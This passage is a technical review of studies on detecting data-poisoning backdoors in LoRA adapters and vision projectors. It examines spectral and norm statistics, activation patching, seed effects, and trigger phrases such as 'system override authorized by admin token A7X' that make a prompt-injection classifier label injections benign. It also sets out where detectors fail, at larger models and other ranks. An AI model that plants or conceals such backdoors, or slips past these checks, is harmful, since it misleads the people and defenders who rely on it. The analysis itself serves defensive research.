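The paper's experiments on individual channels are more useful. For the refusal backdoor, the researchers started from the original projector and added back only the k strongest channels of each matrix's update. With one channel per matrix, the attack never succeeded. With three, it succeeded 75.4 per cent of the time, compared with 91.8 per cent for the full update. If the leading channel of the second matrix's update holds about a fifth of the energy, the top three hold at most about three-fifths, since the second and third are no stronger than the first. So at least about 40 per cent of that update's energy was unnecessary for most of the attack's success.

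They also ran the reverse experiment, removing the strongest channels from the backdoored projector. The refusal model answered 66.7 per cent of questions correctly on clean images, but only 6.0 per cent in this test, which evidently used triggered images. Removing the leading channel of the second matrix raised accuracy to 65.6 per cent. That channel was therefore necessary for the refusals, although the leading channels alone could not produce them.

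Removing channels worked less consistently against the other backdoors. For the oil-painting attack, removing one channel from the first matrix raised the share of harmless responses from 28.9 to 86.9 per cent, but removing one from the second matrix raised it only to 37.9 per cent. For the added-sentence attack, a score of how closely captions matched human ones fell from 0.92 on clean images to 0.37 under attack, and removing up to five channels from either matrix never raised it above 0.42. The claim in *ProjLens* that backdoors occupy a low-rank part of the projector's update therefore has good support for refusals, partial support for two of the other attacks, and little for the added sentence.

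The change in the projector's output was far more concentrated than the change in its weights. The researchers compared the output before and after training for each image and found that most of the change lay along one direction. The similarity of this direction between images was above 99 per cent for three of the backdoors and above 90 per cent for the refusal attack. The outputs for clean images also moved along this direction, and the refusal's probability on those images (averaged per token) rose from 13 to 51 per cent, compared with 97 per cent on triggered images. The researchers suggest that the trigger works by changing how far the output moves along a direction that all images share.

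A diffuse update can have such a concentrated effect because the inputs are not spread evenly across the channels' input directions. A channel's output is its singular value multiplied by the input's component along its input direction. A channel with a singular value of 0.5 and an input component of 40 contributes 20, while one with a singular value of 2 and a component of 1 contributes 2. Singular values don't include the input component, so a detector that uses only the weights could rank the channel that most affects the model's behaviour well down the list.

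### Low rank and dominance

A backdoor is low-rank if a few channels are enough to carry it, and it dominates the spectrum if those channels account for most of the update's strength. The results for the refusal backdoor show that a backdoor can be low-rank without dominating the spectrum. In a LoRA adapter, a backdoor is low-rank almost by definition, since a rank-16 update has at most sixteen channels in total.

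The two properties are useful for different purposes. Removing a backdoor requires that it occupy a few channels that can be found and deleted without harming the ordinary task. *Watch the Weights*, a study of fine-tuned language models, uses a similar property. It finds that the top singular vectors of the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base correspond to newly acquired behaviours, and monitors the model's activations along them. This monitoring works even if the singular values are unremarkable, but it requires running the model.

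A detector based on top share can work only if the backdoor's channels change the shape of the spectrum by more than clean adapters ordinarily differ from each other. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues may have found such a change, but their published AUCs don't establish its direction, and their design doesn't isolate its cause.

One can test the two properties separately on an adapter whose trigger is known. The first test keeps only the k strongest channels of each update and measures attack success and clean accuracy as k rises from 1 to 16. The second compares the top share of each full update with that of the matching update in a clean twin. If attack success were already high at k = 2 but the top share were the same in both adapters, the backdoor would be low-rank and concentrated in the leading channels, but a detector based on top share would miss it.

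## Testing whether norms grow, and in which modules and layers

Update norms hardly distinguished backdoored adapters from clean ones in the attention-only experiments of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, but they separated the two groups almost perfectly in Lelle's experiments, where most direct measures of concentration did no better than chance. Both results can be right, because the two studies trained their adapters differently and compared them with different clean adapters. Whether the larger norms come from the backdoor itself is less certain.

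### Thirty-four adapters and nineteen statistics

The first weight experiment in Lelle's single-author preprint from May 2026 uses 34 rank-16 adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a prompt-injection classifier. Four are clean, each with a different random seed. The other 30 had 15 to 24 poisoned examples in their training data, with the same three seeds at each count. All 34 were trained for 200 steps.

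For each of the 196 updates in an adapter, Lelle computed the normalised norm, several measures of spectral shape, and the log ratio of B's norm to A's. Combining these across modules gave 19 statistics per adapter. Four clean and thirty poisoned adapters form 120 pairs, so each AUC corresponds to a number of pairs in the wrong order:

| Statistic | AUC | Pairs in wrong order | In poisoned adapters |
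|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of normalised norms | 1.000 | 0 | Higher |
| Mean normalised norm, MLP | 0.992 | 1 | Higher |
| Ratio of attention norms to MLP norms | 0.992 | 1 | Lower |
| Mean normalised norm, all modules | 0.983 | 2 | Higher |
| Mean spectral entropy, MLP | 0.917 | 10 | Lower |
| Mean normalised norm, attention | 0.900 | 12 | Higher |
| Mean spectral entropy, all modules | 0.808 | 23 | Lower |
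| Mean participation ratio, all modules | 0.775 | 27 | Lower |
| Direct measures of concentration | 0.52–0.64 | 43–58 | Mixed |

The spread of the norms across modules performs best, but it beats the next two statistics by only one pair of adapters, which is too small a margin to justify preferring it to a plain average of the MLP norms.

The margin is also narrower than the paper claims. Lelle writes that the gap between the highest clean value and the lowest poisoned one is about ten times the spread among the clean adapters. But in units of 10⁻⁴, the clean values run from 1.024 to 1.052 and the poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119, so the gap is 0.010, about a third of the clean spread of 0.028.

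A threshold set at the highest of four clean values is also unsafe. The observed false-alarm rate on those four adapters is zero, but a fifth clean adapter from the same recipe would have a one in five chance of exceeding the threshold, so the expected rate is 20 per cent.

Another number in the paper cannot be right. Lelle's behavioural test missed six poisoned adapters when none of its test phrases cited an RFC, but the norm threshold detected them. The paper reports that these six exceed the highest clean value by 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.81 × 10⁻⁵. The upper end of that range would put an adapter at 1.433 × 10⁻⁴, far above the highest poisoned value in the experiment. It is probably a misprint for 3.81 × 10⁻⁶.

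If the 34 adapters were independent, a statistic chosen in advance would separate the groups perfectly in the expected direction by chance once in 46,376 times. But the thirty poisoned adapters share three seeds and the same clean training examples. If each seed counts as one poisoned adapter, there are only three to compare with the other four, and a statistic would separate them perfectly by chance once in 35 times. With 19 independent statistics and either direction allowed, at least one would separate them perfectly by chance 67 per cent of the time.

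That is too pessimistic, because adapters with the same seed still had different poisoned examples, and the 19 statistics overlap heavily. The poisoned data very likely enlarged the updates in this experiment, but these thirty adapters are much weaker evidence than thirty independent ones would be.

### Is concentration ruled out?

Lelle considers the hypothesis of a dominant singular direction "decisively rejected", and the results for the top share support this. One of the direct measures, the largest singular value divided by the mean singular value, equals the top share times the rank, so at a fixed rank it orders adapters exactly as the top share does. Its AUC was at most 0.64. With four clean and thirty poisoned adapters, an uninformative statistic would average about 0.62 if one always reports the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC.

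But four clean adapters are too few for a decisive rejection. In a sample this small, a statistic with a true AUC of 0.8 would have a standard error of about 0.1, so it could plausibly come out at 0.64 by chance. This experiment therefore does not exclude an effect as large as the one in the attention-only study, where the top shares had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.83.

The entropy results are harder to reconcile with the statement. Entropy in the MLP modules was lower in the poisoned adapters, as the concentration hypothesis predicts, with an AUC of 0.917. If the adapters were independent, an uninformative statistic would do this well in the predicted direction about one time in 500. Entropy over all modules and the participation ratio also moved towards greater concentration. The paper's list of failed concentration measures includes the participation ratio but not entropy.

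Entropy can fall while the top share stays the same. The spectra (4, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 3, 2, 1) both have a top share of 0.40, but the second has lower entropy (1.28 versus 1.33) and a slightly lower participation ratio (2.54 versus 2.58). The poisoned adapters could therefore have somewhat less even spectra in the MLP without one channel standing out. The experiment is evidence against a single dominant direction on average across all the modules. It gives little evidence about one strong channel in one module, since an average over 196 updates would hide it.

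### What a larger norm measures

An update starts at zero, so its norm measures how far training has moved the weights. More steps, a higher learning rate, or examples that are hard to fit can move them further.

In Paul's six-adapter pilot, norms rose with every increase in the number of training steps. At equal numbers of steps, adapters that had learned to prefer harmful answers had the same norms as those that had learned to prefer unhelpful ones. In the full experiment, the adapters that preferred harmful answers also became more compliant with harmful requests as training increased, with a rank correlation of 0.99 across six step counts. Among these adapters, a larger norm would therefore go with more harmful behaviour, but one cannot tell from the norm which behaviour an adapter has learned.

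Every run had 200 steps, so extra steps can't explain Lelle's result, and the difference must come from the data. Each poisoned example labels a prompt injection "benign", which contradicts the pattern in the ordinary examples. Suppose that partway through training the adapter gives the correct label a probability of 99 per cent on each of the 546 ordinary examples, but gives "benign" only 1 per cent on each of five poisoned ones. The errors then add up to about 5.5 on the ordinary examples and 5.0 on the poisoned ones, so the five poisoned examples would influence the weight updates about as much as all the ordinary ones together.

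(Adam would reduce this effect by rescaling the gradients, but a persistent error would still push the same weights the same way at every step.)

This could happen whether or not the adapter ends up with a working backdoor. A second table in the paper includes adapters with fewer or more poisoned examples than the main thirty. The attack success rates for 15 and 20 examples are averages over three seeds.

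| Poisoned examples | Adapters | Attack success | Spread of norms (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2% | 1.043 (1.024–1.052) |
| 3 | 1 | Near 0% | 1.060 |
| 5 | 1 | 0% | 1.101 |
| 10 | 1 | Near 0% | 1.113 |
| 15 | 4 | 31% | 1.079 (1.072–1.086) |
| 20 | 4 | 73% | 1.085 (1.078–1.088) |
| 25 | 1 | 100% | 1.111 |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | 1.133 |

The adapters with three, five and ten poisoned examples all exceed the highest clean value, so the threshold would flag them, although their backdoors don't work. The adapter with ten examples has a slightly larger spread than the one with 25, whose backdoor works every time. Lelle's behavioural test scored the five-example adapter as clean, which is correct as a description of its behaviour.

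Each of these low counts has only one adapter, so the individual values are uncertain. At three examples, the excess over the clean maximum is 0.008, less than a third of the clean range, which could easily be chance. At five and ten examples, the excess is 0.049 and 0.061, about twice the clean range, which is harder to attribute to chance.

One explanation is that the adapter memorised the few contradictory prompts as individual exceptions, which would change the weights without teaching the model to react to the trigger in new prompts. A rank-16 adapter clearly has enough capacity for this. According to *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026), a rank-r update to a d × k matrix cannot fit every assignment of labels once the number of examples exceeds r(d + k − r). For a single query projection in this model, the limit is 16 × (1536 + 1536 − 16) = 48,896, almost ninety times the size of the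 training set. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an update can fit every assignment when the number of examples is below the limit.

Memorisation might also explain why the spread is lower at 15 and 20 examples than at ten. Lelle suggests that the model first encodes something close to the literal trigger, then moves to a more compact rule as poisoned examples accumulate. Unfamiliar RFC citations worked only half to two-thirds as well as the trained one at 15 and 20 examples, but 92 per cent as well at 25. A general rule may need a smaller update than a list of exceptions. But there is only one adapter at ten examples, so the dip may not be real.

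Some evidence connects the norms with the strength of the backdoor. The behavioural test tries many phrases and scores each adapter by its highest attack rate minus the average. Across the 34 adapters, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the spread of the norms. The four clean adapters come last on both measures, which alone would give a correlation of 0.31. The overall figure therefore implies a correlation of about 0.62 among the thirty poisoned adapters. But in that group, attack success rises with the number of poisoned examples, so the norms could be related to either attack success or the number of examples.

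The existing adapters could help show whether higher norms come from the backdoor or from fitting contradictory examples. With 22 poisoned examples, attack success had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across the three seeds, although all three adapters had the same number of contradictory examples to fit. If the norms are consistently higher where the attack worked better, at this and other numbers of poisoned examples, they track the backdoor. A new control could label the same number of injections "benign" without adding the trigger, which would contradict the task just as much but teach no trigger. If these examples raise the norms by the same amount, the statistic detects difficult training data.

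A norm that rises even when an attack fails could help a defender detect an attempt to poison the data. But unpoisoned datasets also contain labelling errors, so an adapter trained on them would also have contradictory examples to fit.

### Growth by projection

The growth was uneven across modules. The table gives the normalised norms averaged over layers and adapters (× 10⁻⁴).

| Projection | Clean | Poisoned | Growth |
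|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 1.643 | 1.657 | 0.87% |
| Key | 1.639 | 1.657 | 1.14% |
| Value | 1.707 | 1.714 | 0.40% |
| Output | 1.801 | 1.826 | 1.40% |
| Gate | 2.850 | 2.933 | 2.91% |
| Up | 2.221 | 2.279 | 2.61% |
| Down | 1.645 | 1.676 | 1.87% |

All three MLP projections grew more than any attention projection, so the ratio of the average attention norm to the average MLP norm fell from 0.758 to 0.746. The change is tiny, but only one of the 120 pairs of adapters is in the wrong order. Multiplying every update by the same factor would leave the ratio unchanged, so the poisoned data affected how the weight changes were distributed across modules as well as their size. The ratio is therefore a better candidate for a signature than the norm itself. It may still reflect contradictory examples rather than a trigger. Computing it for the adapters with three, five and ten poisoned examples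 would be a quick check.

These averages also show that the spread of the norms, which had a perfect AUC, rose mostly because the norms grew unevenly across modules. The mean over all seven projections grew by 1.7 per cent. If every module had grown by that amount, the spread would also have risen by 1.7 per cent, from 1.043 to 1.061. In the thirty poisoned adapters it averaged about 1.089, a rise of 4.4 per cent.

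Differences between projections in the table explain only about a fifth of the added variance. The rest must come mainly from differences between layers within the same projection type. The best-performing statistic therefore depends more on the layer than on whether the module is attention or MLP, and averages over 28 layers can't show which layers grew.

### Replacing activations to find the backdoor

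A module's norm can grow without the module contributing much to the attack. Lelle tested this with activation patching, which replaces some of a model's internal outputs during one run with outputs saved from another.

Lelle ran a clean adapter on 30 injections containing the trigger and saved the outputs of one type of projection in four consecutive layers. Lelle then ran an adapter trained on 25 poisoned examples on the same prompts, replacing its outputs at those projections with the saved ones. If the attack depends on the replaced outputs, it should fail more often. Lelle repeated this for each of the 25 possible windows of four layers and for three types of projection. Without any replacement, the attack succeeded on 22 of the 30 prompts (0.733).

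| Projection | Lowest attack success | Layers | Mean over all windows | Windows below 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.467 | 20–23 | 0.605 | 0 of 25 |
| Gate | 0.100 | 17–20 | 0.371 | 6 of 25 |
| Down | 0.033 | 18–21 | 0.276 | 13 of 25 |

Replacing the down projection's outputs in layers 18 to 21 left only one successful attack out of 30. The gate projection had grown the most, but replacing its outputs reduced the attack's success less. For both MLP projections, the layer windows where replacement was effective were mostly in the second half of the model. An earlier version of the paper had proposed, based on the growth figures, that the backdoor ran through the gate projection, but Lelle withdrew that explanation after this experiment.

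The growth and patching rankings differ, but they measure different things. The down projection comes last in the MLP, so replacing its output removes every change the poisoned adapter made in that MLP, including those in the gate and up projections. Replacing the gate's output leaves any changes to the up and down projections in place. The down projection could therefore rank higher in patching even if its own update contributed almost nothing.

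To find which update matters, one would swap weights rather than outputs, for example by replacing the poisoned adapter's down-projection updates in layers 18 to 21 with the clean adapter's.

The comparison with attention has a similar weakness, because the experiment patched the value projection, which covers only part of what attention does. It did not patch the output projection, which is attention's counterpart of the down projection and also grew the most of the four attention projections. Replacing the value projection's outputs stopped 8 of the 22 successful attacks in the most effective window and about 4 on average, although Lelle calls this projection causally uninvolved. Some of that effect may be general disruption from mixing two runs, which would probably be present in the MLP results too.

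Patching in late layers can also overwrite the backdoor's result without changing the part of the model that detects the trigger. By layer 18, the clean run's outputs may already favour the answer "injection", and substituting them would push the poisoned model towards that answer. It would help to run the reverse experiment and patch the poisoned adapter's MLP outputs into a clean adapter. If the clean adapter then labels triggered injections as benign, those outputs are enough to produce the backdoor behaviour.

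The starting rate of 0.733 is also odd, because the same adapter had an attack success rate of 100 per cent on the full test set. Lelle attributes the difference to the smaller sample and the use of one seed. But if the thirty prompts came from that test set, the attack should have worked on all of them, whatever the sample size, so something else about the prompts, the software or the scoring must have differed. This discrepancy does not invalidate the fall from 22 successes to one, but it is a reason to repeat the experiment with more adapters. In a comment on the paper's Hugging Face page, Lelle describes the mechanism as still open.

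### Why norms were weak in the attention-only study

In the study by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, the Frobenius norm had AUCs of only 0.57 to 0.61. The lack of MLP modules, the most obvious difference from Lelle's recipe, can't fully explain these low AUCs, because the average attention norm alone reached 0.900 in Lelle's experiment. An attention-only adapter also has to fit the entire backdoor into attention, which might make the attention norms grow more.

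Depth is an unlikely cause. The attention-only adapters for Llama 3.2 3B changed layer 21 of 28, which is within the windows where Lelle found patching most effective in a different 28-layer model.

Averaging probably matters more. Lelle's attention figure combines 112 updates, while the attention-only study measured the norms of single updates. Suppose poisoning raises every norm by 1 per cent and each norm varies by 3 per cent from run to run. The norm of one update would then give an AUC of about 0.59. If the variation were independent across modules, the average of 112 norms would vary by only 0.28 per cent and give an AUC of 0.99. Real modules vary together to some extent, so averaging helps less than this. Anyone with Lelle's adapters could measure the effect by computing the AUC of each attention norm in layer 21 alone.

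The poisoning rates overlap, at 2.7 to 4.2 per cent in Lelle's thirty adapters and 1, 3 or 5 per cent in the attention-only study, though the adapters at 1 per cent may have contained weaker backdoors. The payloads differ more, because Lelle's directly contradicts the rest of the training data. A fixed output such as "HACKED" could be easier to learn and, if so, would need smaller changes to the weights. Neither study varied the payload alone.

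The choice of clean adapters may matter most. Lelle's four clean adapters learned one task with one recipe and differed only by seed, so a shift of 1 or 2 per cent was visible. The attention-only study drew its clean adapters from eight varied datasets. If the task alone makes norms vary by 20 per cent, a 2 per cent shift gives an AUC of only 0.53, and averaging over more modules does not help. Adapters on public hubs vary far more than those in either study, so a norm threshold would probably perform there more like it did in the attention-only study, unless the defender can train clean adapters with the suspect's recipe.

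## Repeating the measurement with a new seed, base model, rank or trigger

Downloaded adapters come from many base models and ranks, so a norm threshold is useful only if it still works when these change. Lelle repeated the Qwen 2.5 1.5B experiment on a larger Qwen model and a small Llama model, at two other ranks, and with a different trigger. The task, the 546 clean examples, the seven modules and the 200 training steps stayed the same. The table gives the AUCs of three statistics, each combined over all of an adapter's modules. The spread is the standard deviation of the normalised norms.

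| Recipe | Clean / poisoned adapters | Spread of norms | Mean norm | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 (original) | 4 / 30 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.808 |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 4 / 19 | 0.645 | 0.684 | 0.658 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, rank 16 | 3 / 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 | 0.778 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 3 / 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.778 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 3 / 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.778 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16, new trigger | 3 / 3 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

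Entropy was lower in the poisoned adapters on all three base models, as the concentration hypothesis predicts, but the evidence is weak. With three adapters in each group, an AUC of 0.778 means that the poisoned adapter had lower entropy in seven of the nine poisoned-clean pairs, and a result at least this strong would occur by chance one time in five.

### A larger model from the same family

The backdoor was easier to install in Qwen 2.5 7B than in the 1.5B model. Average attack success in the 7B model was 85 per cent with ten poisoned examples and 96 per cent with fifteen, compared with 31 per cent in the 1.5B model with fifteen.

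But the weights were much less informative. The spread ranged from 5.78 to 6.32 × 10⁻⁵ in the clean adapters and from 5.73 to 6.42 × 10⁻⁵ in the poisoned ones, and 27 of the 76 clean-poisoned pairs were in the wrong order. The best of Lelle's 19 statistics was the mean MLP norm, with an AUC of 0.697. A threshold set at that norm's highest clean value flagged nine of the 19 poisoned adapters.

The cause is visible in the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the average shift between clean and poisoned adapters divided by the standard deviation among the clean ones. Spread values below are in units of 10⁻⁶.

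| | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean mean | 104.3 | 61.3 |
| Shift in poisoned adapters | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Clean standard deviation | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 4.2 | 0.26 |

The shift shrank by a factor of almost nine and the noise almost doubled, so the ratio fell by a factor of about 16. If both groups had normal distributions of equal width, a ratio of 4.2 would give an AUC above 0.99, and a ratio of 0.26 would give 0.57. The observed AUC of 0.645 is consistent with 0.57, because its standard error with four clean adapters is about 0.14.

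The comparison is somewhat unfair because the main 1.5B adapters had 15 to 24 poisoned examples, while 15 of the 19 at 7B had 15 or fewer. But the gap remains when the amount is the same. With 15 poisoned examples, the average spread was 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ above the clean mean in the 1.5B model, where the attack mostly failed. In the 7B model, where the attack nearly always worked, the average spread was no higher than the clean mean, to the published precision.

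That is hard to explain if the spread measures the strength of the backdoor, but easier if it measures how much the weights must change to fit a few contradictory examples, since a larger model may need a smaller change. Lelle similarly suggests that norms are generally lower at 7B because the larger model's representations are already closer to the task.

Failed attacks account for some of the overlap at 7B. The three adapters trained on three poisoned examples, and one of the adapters trained on five, had attack success rates below 12 per cent. Judging by the published means and ranges, leaving these four out would raise the AUC of the spread to about 0.75. But eight of the remaining 15 adapters share one random seed, which tends to give high values whether or not the data are poisoned.

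In a comment on the paper's Hugging Face page, Lelle reports that the AUC of the spread returned to 1.000 on Qwen 2.5 14B, and interprets the 7B result as an artefact rather than a trend with scale. Lelle doesn't say how many adapters this involved, so readers can't tell how surprising a perfect score would be. The 14B result also doesn't help anyone who has to inspect a 7B adapter.

### Seed against poison

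In these experiments, a single seed determines which examples the attacker poisons, the starting values of A, and the order of the training data. At 7B, the seed affected the spread more than the number of poisoned examples did. Including the clean adapters, the values were 5.73 to 6.00 × 10⁻⁵ for seed 1, 6.14 to 6.38 × 10⁻⁵ for seed 2, and 6.23 to 6.42 × 10⁻⁵ for seed 42.

Seed 1 gave the lowest value among the clean adapters and at each of the five poison counts tested with three seeds. If the seed had no effect, there would be a 1 in 81 chance of the same seed giving the lowest value at all five counts.

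Lelle attributes the variation to the starting weights. The seed also determines which examples are poisoned and the order of the data, and the experiment doesn't separate these three effects, but the starting weights are the most likely cause. The choice of poisoned examples can't explain differences among clean adapters. The order of the data is unlikely to have kept seed 1 low at every poison count, because shuffling two datasets of different sizes with the same seed generally gives different orders. But the starting values of A should be the same each time a seed is reused.

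The seeds also distort the comparison between clean and poisoned adapters. Seed 42 was used for nine of the 19 poisoned adapters, including every one with more than 15 poisoned examples, but for only one of the four clean adapters. The adapter with 50 poisoned examples is 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ above the clean mean. The clean adapter with seed 42 is itself between 1.0 and 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ above that mean, so at least a third of the difference is unrelated to the poison.

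Pairing adapters by seed removes this problem. Instead of comparing a poisoned adapter with the clean average, one subtracts the value for the clean adapter with the same seed. The published ranges are enough to do this for seed 1 (values in units of 10⁻⁶):

| Poisoned examples | Spread | Change from clean twin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8 | – |
| 3 | 57.7 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 57.3 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 57.6 | −0.2 |
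| 10 | 60.0 | +2.2 |
| 15 | 58.0 | +0.2 |

All six adapters had a low spread because of their seed, and the subtraction cancels that effect. The remaining differences don't increase steadily. Three of the five poisoned adapters have a lower spread than their twin, including the one with seven examples, whose attack worked at least 58 per cent of the time. The one with 15 examples, whose attack worked at least 92 per cent of the time, is only 0.3 per cent above its twin.

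Pairing may work better with more poison. The seed-42 adapter with 25 poisoned examples exceeds its clean twin by at least 0.8 × 10⁻⁶, and the one with 50 exceeds it by at least 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. So pairing would probably recover a signal at 7B, but with many more poisoned examples than an attacker needs.

Comparing twins might reveal smaller effects if poisoned examples replaced clean ones instead of being added to them, because the examples would then also stay in the same order.

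### Could an inspector pair adapters?

Someone inspecting a downloaded adapter would need the seed, the training program and the clean training data. They might sometimes be able to recover the seed. Because the matrix A starts from pseudorandom numbers, they could generate the starting A for popular seeds such as 42 and check whether any resembles the A in the file. This would work only if training had not moved A too far and nobody had rewritten the two factors afterwards.

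The data are a bigger obstacle. Another dataset for the same task would shift the norms by an unknown amount, possibly more than the poison does. Asking the uploader for the original data doesn't help much either. If the uploader supplies the poisoned dataset, an adapter trained on it will have the same backdoor, so the inspector would have to find the poisoned examples before training a clean twin. If the uploader supplies a clean version, the retrained weights won't match the file. Allowing for small differences between machines, that mismatch would itself be grounds for suspicion, and the inspector wouldn't need the norms.

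As a more practical substitute, Lelle proposes measuring each adapter's difference from the average of several clean adapters with different seeds. For a single statistic such as the spread, this can't change the AUC, because subtracting the same number from every adapter's value leaves their order unchanged. A separate baseline for each of the 196 modules could help, but only if the seed and the poison affect the modules differently.

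Training more clean adapters doesn't make poisoned ones easier to distinguish either. If the standard deviation between seeds is σ, the difference between a suspect and the average of n clean adapters has a standard deviation of σ√(1 + 1/n). That is 1.12σ for four clean adapters and never falls below σ, because the suspect still has its own seed. The extra adapters do help the inspector estimate the false-alarm rate more accurately.

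### A small Llama model

Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, so each adapter has 112 updates. Three of the six adapters were poisoned, with 25 poisoned examples each, and both groups used seeds 1, 2 and 42. The attack worked well for seeds 2 and 42 but only about 30 per cent of the time for seed 1.

The mean norm was higher in all three poisoned adapters than in any clean one. The lowest poisoned value, 1.8103 × 10⁻⁴, was 1.1 per cent above the highest clean value, 1.7905 × 10⁻⁴. The spread, which had been the best statistic on Qwen 1.5B, was in the expected order for only five of the nine pairs of poisoned and clean adapters.

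Three other statistics also had an AUC of 1.000, but they add little. The mean norm over all modules is a weighted average of the attention and MLP means, so it must separate the groups perfectly if those two do. The fourth statistic compares the norm of B, which starts at zero and grows in training, with the norm of A. All four probably reflect the same growth in the updates, and perfect separation is weak evidence with only three adapters in each group.

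The result partly supports using norms, since the mean norm had also done well on Qwen 1.5B. But a defender who had chosen the spread for its perfect score on Qwen would have missed the backdoors in Llama. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues likewise concluded that the shift between clean and poisoned adapters depends on the model family.

### Narrow and broad triggers

Lelle's explanation for the change of statistic starts with the different triggers the two models learned from the same training phrase, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". The Qwen 1.5B adapters responded to references to RFCs, while the Llama adapters responded to the opening word "per".

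In the two Llama adapters where the attack worked well, prompts beginning with "per" set off the backdoor 84 to 90 per cent of the time on average, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for other openings. The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", included as a control, set it off 85 to 90 per cent of the time, apparently because Llama's tokeniser splits off the same "per" token. The original trigger in capitals did so only 5 to 8 per cent of the time.

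The hypothesis is that a narrow trigger changes a few modules a lot, which raises the spread, whereas a broad trigger changes all modules by a similar amount, which raises the mean. Lelle presents this as unconfirmed, and the evidence is weak because it comes from two base models that differ in many ways besides the breadth of the trigger.

The growth figures for individual projections also fit this explanation poorly. If the broad trigger in Llama raised all norms evenly, its projections should have grown by similar amounts, but the changes ranged from −1.2 per cent for the down projection to +4.1 per cent for the gate projection. That range is wider than on Qwen 1.5B (0.4 to 2.9 per cent). The 7B model does not fit well either. According to Lelle's Hugging Face comment, it also compressed the trigger into the RFC token, but the spread did not separate its adapters.

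A direct test would vary the breadth of the trigger within one model. For example, the Llama training data could include extra, correctly labelled injections that begin with "per" but contain no RFC reference. These should force the model to learn a narrower trigger, and if the hypothesis is right, the spread would rise. Clean adapters would need the same extra examples, to rule out the added data as the cause of any difference.

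### Other ranks

At ranks 8 and 32, Lelle trained three clean adapters and three with 25 poisoned examples. The spread separated the groups perfectly at both ranks (values in units of 10⁻⁴):

| Rank | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.775–0.813 | 0.829–0.855 |
| 16 | 1.024–1.052 | 1.062–1.119 |
| 32 | 1.255–1.281 | 1.304–1.343 |

At each rank, poisoned adapters therefore still have higher values than clean ones, although the rank-16 threshold misses every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flags every clean one at rank 32. Doubling the rank from 8 to 16, or from 16 to 32, raises the clean values by 20 to 30 per cent, whereas poisoning raises them by only 4 to 6 per cent at any one rank.

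Lelle notes that an adapter's configuration file normally states its rank, so a defender can look up the right threshold, and suggests developing a version of the statistic that corrects for rank. The simplest correction, dividing the spread by a power of the rank, fails for these adapters because no single power classifies all of them correctly. The threshold would have to grow as the rank to a power of 0.34–0.39 from rank 8 to 16, but 0.27–0.31 from rank 16 to 32. Including the scaling factor α/r doesn't help if α is fixed, because that only adds another power of the rank.

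A separate threshold for each rank avoids this, but requires clean adapters at each rank and for each base model. Three clean adapters per rank are also too few to set a reliable threshold.

At rank 8, the attack worked only 53 per cent of the time, yet the weights still separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly. Lelle sees this as an advantage, since a weight test could catch a backdoor that is only partly installed. But we would expect the same result if the norms respond to contradictory training examples, because the rank-8 adapters had as many of those as the others. The lower success rate also may not come from the smaller number of channels alone, because if α stayed the same, the scaling factor changed too.

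### Which findings about placement persist

On Qwen 1.5B at rank 16, every MLP projection grew more than every attention projection. The table shows how well that pattern holds in other setups, using simple averages of the published growth figures. The last column gives the mean attention norm divided by the mean MLP norm. For Qwen 7B, the growth figures cover only adapters with at least 15 poisoned examples, while the AUC covers all 19 adapters.

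| Recipe | Attention growth | MLP growth | Fastest MLP projection | AUC of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | 1.4% | 3.4% | Gate | 0.778 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | 1.0% | 2.5% | Gate | 0.992 |
| Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | 1.9% | 1.9% | Gate | 0.667 |
| Qwen 7B, rank 16 | 0.6% | 1.1% | Up | 0.526 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, rank 16 | 1.2% | 1.9% | Gate | 0.778 |

The MLP grew more than attention on average in four of the five recipes. At rank 32 the two averages were practically equal (1.91 against 1.86 per cent), and the value and output projections grew more than the up and down projections. Lelle describes the MLP's lead as preserved in direction at every rank, which is true of the averages, but at rank 32 the lead is too small for a defender to measure. The ratio looked promising at rank 16 but did much worse at the other ranks and was close to chance at 7B.

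Every MLP projection grew more than every attention projection on Qwen 1.5B at ranks 8 and 16, but this stricter pattern held in none of the other recipes. In Llama the MLP down projection shrank, and at 7B the attention output projection grew more than the MLP gate and down projections.

The gate projection grew fastest in every recipe except 7B, where the up projection grew by 1.6 per cent and the gate projection by 0.8 per cent. In the three 7B adapters with 25 or more poisoned examples, the figures were 3.6 and 1.7 per cent. But those three adapters all use seed 42, and Lelle compares them with the average of four clean adapters with different seeds. The seed alone can change the norms this much, so we can't conclude that the up projection matters more in this model without comparing them with the clean seed-42 adapter.

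Activation patching could show which modules the attack depends on in each model, but the only patching experiment used Qwen 1.5B at rank 16. It is therefore unknown whether the down projection in the middle-to-late layers is as important in other models or at other ranks.

### A different trigger

The last replication used the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which is about twice as long as the RFC phrase and has no single rare word for the model to rely on. Across three adapters trained with 25 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 67 to 90 per cent of the time. Slightly altered versions of the phrase, such as one with "approved" in place of "authorized", often still triggered the attack, but references to RFCs did not.

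Lelle reports behavioural results for these adapters but no norms, entropies or other weight statistics, so it is unknown whether even the original 1.5B signature is still present when the trigger changes.

This gap is unfortunate because a weight test would be especially useful here. When Lelle removed every phrase resembling the new trigger from the behavioural test, it no longer distinguished the poisoned adapters from a clean one. The three poisoned adapters scored 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and the clean one scored 0.029.

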